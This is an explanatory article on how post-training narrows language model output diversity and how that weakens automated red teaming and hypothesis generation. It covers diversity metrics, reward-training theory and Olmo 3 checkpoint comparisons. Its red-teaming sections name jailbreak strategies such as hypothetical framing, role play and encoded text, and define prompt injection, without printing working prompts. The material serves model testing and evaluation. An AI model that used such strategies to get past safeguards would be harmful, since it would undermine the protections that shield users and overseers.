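# Output diversity in post-trained language models and its effect on automated red teaming and hypothesis generation

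## Red teaming, idea generation and how their variety is measured

Output diversity is how much the texts in a set differ from one another. For a language model, the set may be a batch of answers to one prompt or a long list of items written on request. Researchers study it because the training that makes a language model a helpful and safe assistant may also make its answers more alike. This matters little to someone who needs only one good answer, such as a recipe, but other uses depend on the whole set. In automated red teaming, developers use one model to search for inputs that make another model fail, and a search that keeps returning to one kind of input misses other failures. In hypothesis generation, a model proposes research ideas, and repeated versions of the same idea add little.

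Extreme narrowing is called mode collapse. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, used the term for generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of generators that could end up producing one sample or a few near-copies. Rios-Sialer points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) that writers on language models use the term loosely. In all these uses, outputs concentrate on a few types although many others would be valid.

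### From base model to assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The open model family that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues present in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is the collective name for the later stages that correct this mismatch. An aligned model is one whose post-training aimed at helpfulness and safety, whether or not it achieved them.

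Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in post-training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. For this step in training InstructGPT, an early assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors.

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that. Labelers mark which of two responses they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73% chance. The language model then trains to maximize

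E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it learned, and an unrestrained model could settle on a single high-reward answer.

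Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but without a separate reward model and without sampling new text during training. It trains directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it adjusts most on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

In mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer, so training does not need a model of human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model reached it by a new method or the usual one.

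Developers combine these stages in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues made their Think and Instruct models by taking a base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards. They made another model, RL-Zero, by applying verifiable rewards directly to the base model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and a larger teacher model provides feedback on each token.

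The distinction between base and post-trained models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces late in base-model training, and Muse Glimmer's developers used synthetic reasoning traces at the same stage. A recent base model may therefore have already been trained on plenty of assistant-style text, so comparing it with its post-trained descendant can understate the effect of such text on variety.

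### Attacker, target and judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the red-teaming loop. An attacker model writes test inputs, the target (the model under test) replies to each, and a judge classifies each reply as a failure or not. The attacker was Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, which continued a prompt introducing a list of questions to ask someone. The target was the same model, prompted to act as a chatbot. The judge was a smaller classifier that flagged offensive replies. A judge can also be a few lines of code, such as a search for social security numbers to detect leaked personal data.

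The loop can also run with feedback. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes this version as an algorithm with a budget of K attempts. The attacker proposes an input, the target runs it and the judge checks the outcome. After a failure, the attacker receives a criticism of the attempt and tries again. The episode ends at the first success, so the loop yields at most one working attack per task.

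OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a method in which one model brainstorms goals, such as kinds of forbidden advice, and a separate model learns to attack ChatGPT to achieve each goal. Either the goals or the attacks can lack variety. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which covers a later model trained as an attacker, explains that the company automates red teaming because existing approaches do not scale.

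The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as causing a failure. Some researchers instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one of the permitted attempts succeeds. That rate means little unless the number of attempts per scenario is also reported.

Generating research ideas follows a similar loop. A model proposes hypotheses on a topic, a person or another model filters out duplicates, known results and ideas that look unworkable, and someone runs experiments on the rest. An attacker can try thousands of inputs in an afternoon, but a single hypothesis may take weeks to test, so very few proposals get past the filter. If the filter always favors the same kinds of ideas, it can turn a varied pool into a narrow shortlist, and anyone who looks only at the shortlist may blame the proposing model for the lack of variety.

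### Diversity within a set, coverage of a list

Suppose an attacker writes twenty attacks that differ in topic and wording, but each asks the target to imagine a world in which the forbidden thing is allowed. The set is diverse when measured by wording, but every attack uses the same strategy, or general approach, which is hypothetical framing. The set therefore covers only one strategy on a list of ten known ones. If the target resists hypothetical framing, all twenty attacks may fail.

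Output diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. Coverage is the share of an external reference, such as a list of strategies, kinds of failure or ideas, that the set reaches. Coverage matters in security testing because a target is only as robust as it is against the technique that works best on it. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes this argument for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. A test that omits the most effective technique overstates robustness, however many attacks it contains.

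Under this measure, a technique counts as covered only if at least one attack using it succeeded. Against a strong target, an attacker may try all ten techniques but succeed with only two. Its low coverage then reflects the target's strength at least as much as any lack of variety in its attacks.

### The measures

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of diversity. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. The common measures combine these properties in different proportions, which is why two measures can give conflicting results for the same set.

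Self-BLEU deals with wording alone. BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates a text by how many of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in reference texts. Zhu and colleagues score each text in a set against all the others and average:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/n) · Σ BLEU(sᵢ, all other texts in S)

A higher self-BLEU score means less diversity. Using word pairs only, "write a poem about rain" and "write a song about rain" share two of their four pairs, so each scores 0.5; full BLEU combines several lengths of n-gram. Self-BLEU misses paraphrases. "How can I calm my dog?" and "What settles a nervous puppy?" share no word pairs and score zero, though they ask for nearly the same thing. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions reports that self-BLEU detects mode collapse poorly. Values from different papers are also hard to compare, because a larger set offers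 more chances of a match and because papers calculate the score differently. Perez and colleagues, for example, took each attack's highest BLEU against a sample of 1,000 others instead of an average. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, uses a related measure, EAD, which counts distinct n-grams and divides by the number expected from a uniform random draw.

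Mean pairwise embedding distance is an attempt to get at meaning. An encoder network turns each text into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The cosine distance d between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The measure is the average over all pairs:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j

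If two of three outputs are identical and the third is unrelated, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, and their mean is 0.67. A set with fewer kinds of output can have a higher mean if those kinds are further apart. Twenty attacks split evenly between two kinds, with a distance of 1 between kinds and 0 within them, have a mean of 0.53. Twenty attacks split evenly among five kinds, with a distance of 0.5 between kinds and 0 within them, have a mean of only 0.42. The mean also rises more slowly as the number of kinds grows. In a large set split evenly among unrelated kinds, doubling the number of kinds from ten to twenty raises the mean only from about 0.90 to 0.95.

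Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures and advise against this one, although it is popular. Results also depend heavily on the encoder, because one built to represent style will not capture differences in meaning. Damianakis and Psounis warn that surface edits can inflate the distances between attacks that are really the same.

The Vendi score has a scale that is easier to read. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers speak of the effective number of species in a population. Put the similarity of every pair of outputs in an n × n table K, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, and compute the eigenvalues λ of K/n. They are never negative and sum to 1, so they behave like the shares of separate types. Then

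Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Twenty identical texts score 1 and twenty unrelated ones score 20. The three outputs above have eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and score 1.89. Rare items add little to the score. Ninety copies of one text and ten of an unrelated one score only 1.38, although there are two distinct texts. This is a problem for red teaming, where the rare output may be the important finding. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants with an adjustable "order", and low orders are more sensitive to rare items. Faults in the similarity function used to fill the table still affect every variant.

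If someone has sorted the outputs into categories, Shannon entropy applies directly:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of outputs in category c. Its exponential is the effective number of categories. Twenty attacks spread evenly over five strategies have an entropy of 1.61, or five effective strategies. Put sixteen in one strategy and one in each of the other four, and the entropy falls to 0.78, or 2.2 effective strategies. The twenty hypothetical framings score zero. Everything here rests on the sorting. Two strategies that are near twins count as fully as two with nothing in common, and differences inside a category disappear.

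The share of taxonomy cells filled is the simplest measure of coverage:

coverage = cells with at least one qualifying output / all cells

Both five-strategy sets fill five of the ten cells and score 50%, because being lopsided doesn't lower a set's coverage. The score also depends heavily on the size of the cells, which is why Friedman and Dieng object to bin-counting. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. An attacker that succeeded with one sub-technique in each class would cover 100% of the classes, 18% of the techniques and 5% of the sub-techniques. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison needs an equal number of attempts. Failures missing from the taxonomy add nothing to the score.

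Gibberish and wrong answers can raise any of these numbers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute embedding distance twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. The difference between the two results is the variety that comes from errors. Red teamers can similarly measure diversity among only the successful attacks, though there may be too few of them to support firm conclusions.

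### Three causes of a narrow set

If post-training narrows a model's outputs in general, the effect should appear in poems and product names as well as in attacks. Testing this requires comparing a base model with its post-trained versions on the same harmless tasks under the same sampling settings, preferably with a checkpoint from after each stage of post-training.

Refusal can also narrow the set of attacks. A model with safety training may decline to write certain attacks, or write only mild ones, so whole topics go missing even if its outputs are as varied as ever on the requests it accepts. Counting refusals is a start, but a better test is to compare two versions of an attacker that differ only in their refusal training, or to give one attacker harmful and harmless versions of the same task.

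The reward used in further training can also reduce an attacker's diversity. If it depends only on success, it reinforces whatever worked, even when the attacker starts as a base model. Perez and colleagues started with a pretrained model that had no assistant training, and they still added a KL penalty to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-reward question. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers need to track one attacker's diversity through training and compare it with an otherwise identical run that also rewards variety.

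One system can have all three problems, and a single diversity score cannot show how much each contributes. They also need different remedies. Swapping in a base model does not change a reward based only on success, and a diversity bonus will not necessarily get a model to write attacks it would otherwise refuse to write.

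## Theory: why training narrows outputs, and when that loses discoveries

General post-training and training with a reward based only on success often maximize the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The best solution to that objective has an exact form, so developers can calculate how much it would narrow outputs before they train anything.

### The optimum of reward training

For a single prompt, with π0 as the reference model, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximize

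Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π0(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for enforcing a constraint such as the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π0(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

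π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to sum to 1. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose an attacker uses hypothetical framing half the time, role play 30% of the time and encoded text 20% of the time, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The table shows the optimum for a strong penalty (β = 1) and a weaker one (β = 0.1). For comparison, the last column shows probabilities proportional to reward.

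| Attack type | Reward | Before training | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Proportional to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 1.0 | 50% | 57.7% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Role play | 0.8 | 30% | 28.3% | 7.5% | 34.8% |
| Encoded text | 0.5 | 20% | 14.0% | 0.25% | 21.7% |
| Entropy (bits) | | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.41 | 1.53 |

At β = 0.1, the effective number of types (here 2 to the power of the entropy) falls from 2.8 to 1.3, even though encoded text earns half the reward of hypothetical framing. These probabilities are the optimum of the training objective, so the drop does not reflect a training error.

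*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this optimum is unique and gives some probability to every option the reference model could produce. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. With encoded text at 0.25% after training, a sample of 100 attacks has a 22% chance of including any, whereas before training it was nearly certain to include some.

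Dividing the optimum for one output by the optimum for another removes the scaling:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π0(a) / π0(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and a small β magnifies them. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of a low setting, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies an output's relative probability by about 22,000.

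Switching from reverse KL to forward KL helps less than many researchers had assumed. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so the penalty is large when the trained model drops something the reference model does. GX-Chen and colleagues show that forward KL can also specify a narrow target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives its optimum, π*(y) = β · π0(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with β = 0.1, the probabilities are 84.8%, 11.6% and 3.6%. Forward KL clearly leaves encoded text with more probability than reverse KL does, but hypothetical framing still dominates, and its probability reaches 98% at β = 0.01.

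If developers train in rounds and use each round's result as the next reference model, the exponential factors multiply and outputs narrow further. After two rounds at β = 0.1, hypothetical framing reaches 98.9% and encoded text falls to 0.002%. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies this effect in a simplified model of a discovery loop, where a system proposes candidates and retrains on those that pass a check. Without a fixed reference, early successes gain an advantage that compounds with each round and can leave valid alternatives permanently undiscovered. A lasting penalty for distance from the original base model limits that distortion.

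### When every success earns the same reward

Many attackers and reasoning models train on a yes/no reward. Suppose hypothetical framing and role play always succeed and earn 1, while encoded text always fails and earns 0. Both successful types get the same exponential factor, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3 and training doesn't narrow the choice between them. At the optimum, the attacker uses hypothetical framing about 62.5% of the time, role play about 37.5%, and encoded text almost never.

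Training does not widen the choice between equally rewarded answers either. If the reference model prefers one valid answer to another by 99 to 1, the optimum keeps that ratio, and lowering β does not change it. This is why GX-Chen and colleagues list equal verifiable rewards among the settings that tend to give a target with a single peak.

Narrowing beyond the reference model's own preferences must therefore have another source, such as unequal success rates. Against a chatbot that samples its replies, one attack may succeed 90% of the time and another 60%. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack's reward as the average toxicity score over the target's possible replies. With a yes/no judge, that average is the success rate. At β = 0.1, the 0.3 difference in reward multiplies the first attack's probability relative to the second by e³, or about 20.

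A yes/no reward narrows an attacker much less when the target responds the same way every time than when its replies are random. Suppose 90% of framing attacks and 60% of role-play attacks always work, and the rest always fail. Training keeps the working attacks of both types, so the ratio of framing to role-play attacks rises by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

The course of training can also narrow outputs among equal successes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a minimal model that chooses directly among outcomes and adjusts its preferences in small steps to raise expected reward. With p for an outcome's current probability and a for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, the log ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

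d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Two equally rewarded outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one receives the larger update. Suppose training starts again from 50% hypothetical framing, 30% role play and 20% encoded text, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and no KL penalty. By the time encoded text has fallen to 1%, hypothetical framing has risen to about 78% and role play has dropped to about 21%. The updates then shrink, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero.

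With a KL penalty in the objective, the optimum still has the 5-to-3 ratio, and training that truly converged would end there. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds with or without KL regularization. They concede in their discussion that the penalty works against the collapse and needs careful tuning. Without a penalty, any mixture of outputs that are certain to succeed earns the maximum reward, so the path of training determines which mixture the model ends up with. This applies to at least one prominent model family, since Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Think models had no KL penalty.

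A toy experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports the mechanism. They trained a model to move around a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarding regions. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each sampled output against others in its group. The model put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for entropy. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, the model recovered all the regions. In theory, this correction makes probabilities proportional to reward, as in the table's last column. Kwon and colleagues use a different method to pursue the same kind of target in red teaming.

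Sampling also puts rare successes at a disadvantage. If each update uses 16 sampled outputs, a valid output with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of updates, and training cannot reinforce it in those updates, however good it is.

### Typicality bias

The reward, treated so far as a fair measure of quality, may itself favor typical text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which also introduces a prompting method of that name, argues that human preference data contains a typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favor such text when comparing answers, the reward model learns that preference too.

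They write the learned reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the base model finds likely:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π0(y)

A noise term that depends only on the prompt drops out later. Here α is the strength of the bias, and the base model's probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally good answers, the model then samples from the base distribution raised to the power γ, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/γ. With γ = 2, base shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. If the rewards did not favor typical answers, the base shares would stay the same.

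The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher log-probability under the base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log-probability to one above it raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

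A second test used five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Not all of the preferences came from humans. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one dataset, and another combined preferences from different sources.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clearer or better organized one may deserve its higher helpfulness rating, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. Some of α could therefore reflect real quality rather than a preference for familiar text.

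The size of the effect is even less certain. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the entire response. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly into the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would raise a 50% share to 97%. Dividing α by the response length first, as the regression implies, gives γ = 1.57 for a ten-token answer and only 1.03 for a 200-token one. The data support the direction of the bias much better than any specific amount of narrowing, and they suggest a bigger effect on short answers, such as names, than on long ones.

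Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves a preference that the raters really have. The same paper also limits the scope of this explanation, because supervised fine-tuning showed no built-in tendency to narrow outputs. Depending on the model and the data, it could raise or lower diversity toward the target.

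Replacing human raters with a model may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge, which suggests that much of the preference for predictable text is already in the base model.

In red teaming, the judge usually scores the target's reply, so an attack gets no direct bonus for sounding familiar. Typicality bias can still affect an attacker built from an assistant, because the assistant's narrowed distribution serves as π0 when the attacker is trained.

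### When narrowness costs discoveries

A narrow attacker can still be the better choice if its favorite attacks work often enough. Let p_i be the probability that one attempt reveals failure type i. The chance of missing that type in n independent attempts is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of distinct types found is

D(n) = Σ (1 − (1 − p_i)^n)

Avestimehr and colleagues use the same formula for discovery loops, where p_i is the probability that the model proposes valid idea i and the checker accepts it.

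Suppose a target has 100 types of failure. A broad attacker finds each type with probability 0.002 per attempt, so its overall success rate is 20%. A narrow attacker finds each of five types with probability 0.11 and the other 95 with a combined probability of 0.05, so its overall success rate is 60%.

| Attempts | Broad: successes | Broad: distinct types | Narrow: successes | Narrow: distinct types |
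|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 86 | 600 | 44 |

The narrow attacker leads in distinct types found until about the 35th attempt. Early on, few successes repeat a type, so the number of types found depends mostly on the success rate. After that, the narrow attacker has usually found its five common types and keeps finding them again, so progress depends on the rare ones. At 1,000 attempts it has three times as many successes as the other attacker but about half as many distinct types. Ranked by attack success rate, it would come first at every budget.

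The relevant budget is the number of attacks or hypotheses someone can test. A red team that can run thousands of attacks is well past the point where a broad generator overtakes a narrow one. A laboratory that can test only ten hypotheses may be in the first row, where a generator with a few reliable kinds of idea does better. However, this comparison assumes that every discovery is equally valuable and that the target stays the same. Once developers fix the five common failures, the narrow attacker's success rate drops from 60% to 5%, while the broad attacker's drops only from 20% to 19%.

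Reasoning models show a similar reversal. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training with verifiable rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. The same formula applies if p_i is the chance of solving problem i. Training can make the model more reliable on easy problems but leave it unable to solve hard ones. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models overtook models trained this way when given many attempts. These results concern correct answers, not kinds of failure, so they support the shape of the curves but don't show where an attacker's curves would cross.

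Each new discovery also takes more proposals as a search goes on. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a case where the probabilities of the remaining discoveries follow a Zipf law, falling as a power of their rank, with an exponent a greater than 1. The number of proposals needed for D distinct discoveries then grows as D^a, so with an exponent of 2, finding twice as many takes four times as many proposals.

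Errors in checking also become more serious. If one proposal in 1,000 is a new and genuine finding, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the others, false discoveries outnumber genuine ones by about ten to one. This problem is especially serious in hypothesis generation, where checks are usually less reliable than a computer-verified proof.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Nobody running a real test knows the p_i or the number of failure types. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, the automated generation of inputs to find software bugs. Each test input corresponds to an animal caught, and the program behavior it triggers corresponds to the animal's species. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare behaviors already found carry information about those not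 yet found.

The Good–Turing estimator gives the probability that the next test reveals something new:

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ the number of species seen exactly once. If many finds are one-offs, more are probably waiting. Chao's estimator gives the total number of species:

S = S_seen + f₁² / (2 f₂)

where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. If there are none, the added term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

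In a typical run of 100 attempts, the broad attacker from the example finds 18 failure types, 16 of them once and two of them twice. Good–Turing gives a 16% chance that the next attempt finds a new type, and Chao's formula estimates 18 + 256/4 = 82 types in total. The narrow attacker typically finds its five common types many times and five others once each. For this attacker, Good–Turing gives 5%, and Chao's formula estimates 10 + 10 = 20 types. The true number is 100 in both cases, but the narrow attacker's results suggest that it has already found half of them.

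More attempts would correct the estimate in this example, because the 95 rare types are equally likely and would start to appear twice. Stronger narrowing can make the method fail. If those 95 types shared a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the attacker would find only its five common types in about three out of five runs of 1,000 attempts. No type would appear exactly once in those runs, so Good–Turing would give a 0% chance of finding anything new and Chao's formula would give a total of five.

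Even then, the Good–Turing estimate is roughly right for this attacker, which is unlikely to find anything new, but it does not apply to other attackers. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) states that such guarantees hold only for vulnerabilities that the testing tool can generate and the checker can recognize. For a discovery loop, Avestimehr and colleagues likewise treat Good–Turing as a measure of how much the current generator repeats itself, not of how many valid ideas remain undiscovered. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet produced. This estimate is reasonable for studying one model, but it does not measure how much there is to know.

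Attackers that learn during a test also violate the basic formulas' assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution. In practice, the estimators can tolerate some learning. Böhme tested them on six open-source programs using AFL, a fuzzer that adapts to what it finds, for a combined 8.2 months of running time. Bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of tests grew. Estimation is harder with very small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) applied several estimators to 15 answers from a language model to one question, and Chao's estimator overshot, so estimates can be too high or too low.

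The usual error margins also become invalid if a developer checks the estimate repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it looks good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. The basic method requires test inputs drawn from the tasks the system will meet after release. An extension allows inputs from another distribution if the difference between the two distributions is known. An automated attacker's prompts are not a sample of ordinary use, and the methods of future human attackers are unknown, so a low bound from automated attacks would not transfer to those attackers.

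A more direct check is to run a second attacker that was trained differently. Böhme suggests measuring how much the search spaces of different fuzzers overlap. In the example, the broad attacker finds 18 types in 100 attempts, and only about two of them would be among the ten that the narrow attacker finds. The other 16 or so bring the combined count to about 26, which already exceeds the narrow attacker's estimated total of 20.

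## Controlled comparisons of base and post-trained models

Researchers measure how much post-training narrows outputs by giving related models the same prompts, drawing several outputs from each and comparing the spread. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited study of models that summarize text, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback left outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did. Karouzos and colleagues describe the result as a loss of variety both among several outputs for one prompt and across outputs for different prompts. An attacker model whose outputs varied too little across prompts would keep using one approach however its operators changed the request.

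### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues studied one main task, while Karouzos and colleagues made a much broader comparison using Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three checkpoints each from the Think and Instruct lineages, and six RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

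Supervised fine-tuning for the Think lineage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct lineage, it used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models, with the reasoning traces removed.

The 15 tasks cover summarization, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, story writing and conversation, including on contested topics. Each model wrote 16 outputs per prompt, for about 500 prompts in most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues removed any reasoning text before measuring diversity, so their results describe the variety of final answers. They mainly measured diversity by mean pairwise embedding distance. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

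| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same diversity but lose it at different stages. Think loses almost all of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which leaves little for DPO to remove. Instruct still has some when DPO begins, and DPO removes much of it. These results are averages, and tasks differ widely. Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only 20% on XSum, a news summarization dataset.

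Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the 38-point loss in the Instruct row is the net result of two rounds. The first round reduced diversity steeply, and the second partly restored it, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase output diversity as well as reduce it, which agrees with the theoretical finding that it does not inherently do either.

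Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think's two teachers gave answers that were too similar, and they advise developers who value variety to draw on more sources. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The Instruct data also differed in format and content, and the model learned from it after the Think data. A cleaner test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and ten in the other.

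### Reinforcement learning did less damage than expected

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so in theory it could have made the models settle on one of several equally rewarded answers. On average it barely reduced diversity, and Think became slightly more varied. The clearest exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning lowered Instruct's diversity by 37 points. GSM8K is close to what the stage trains for, since each problem has one checkable answer. Most of the other tasks, such as writing stories, have no checkable answer to reward, so a small average change over all 15 tasks is weak evidence about an attacker that trains on the same task it will perform.

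The 93% of diversity kept by RL-Zero partly reflects how little training changed these models. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In story writing, RL-Zero kept all of the base model's diversity, but a judge model preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. These results show that reinforcement learning does not always reduce diversity, but a developer who wanted a capable assistant would have had to train further, with unknown effects on diversity.

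Karouzos and colleagues also compared RL-Zero models trained with different rewards. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. They infer that more specific rewards narrow a model more, but the evidence is weak. The 99% depends heavily on a single code-reasoning task, CRUXEval, on which the instruction-following model was twice as varied as the base model. Without that task, its average is about 93%. The model trained on general rewards, which should have narrowed least if the inference were right, kept about 87%.

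### Sampling and reasoning as possible explanations

Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, which could distort the comparison because a low temperature favors likely tokens and makes outputs more alike. At the base model's recommended temperature of 1.0, its embedding distance averaged 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the matched setting made it look somewhat less varied than it would be in normal use. The gap to Think and Instruct, at about 0.12 and 0.11, is much larger. However, the check covered only the base model, so it does not show how much variety the assistants would regain at a higher temperature.

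Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering keeps Think's answers similar. They made the three Think checkpoints answer directly by starting each reply with an empty block of reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on the programming test HumanEval. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

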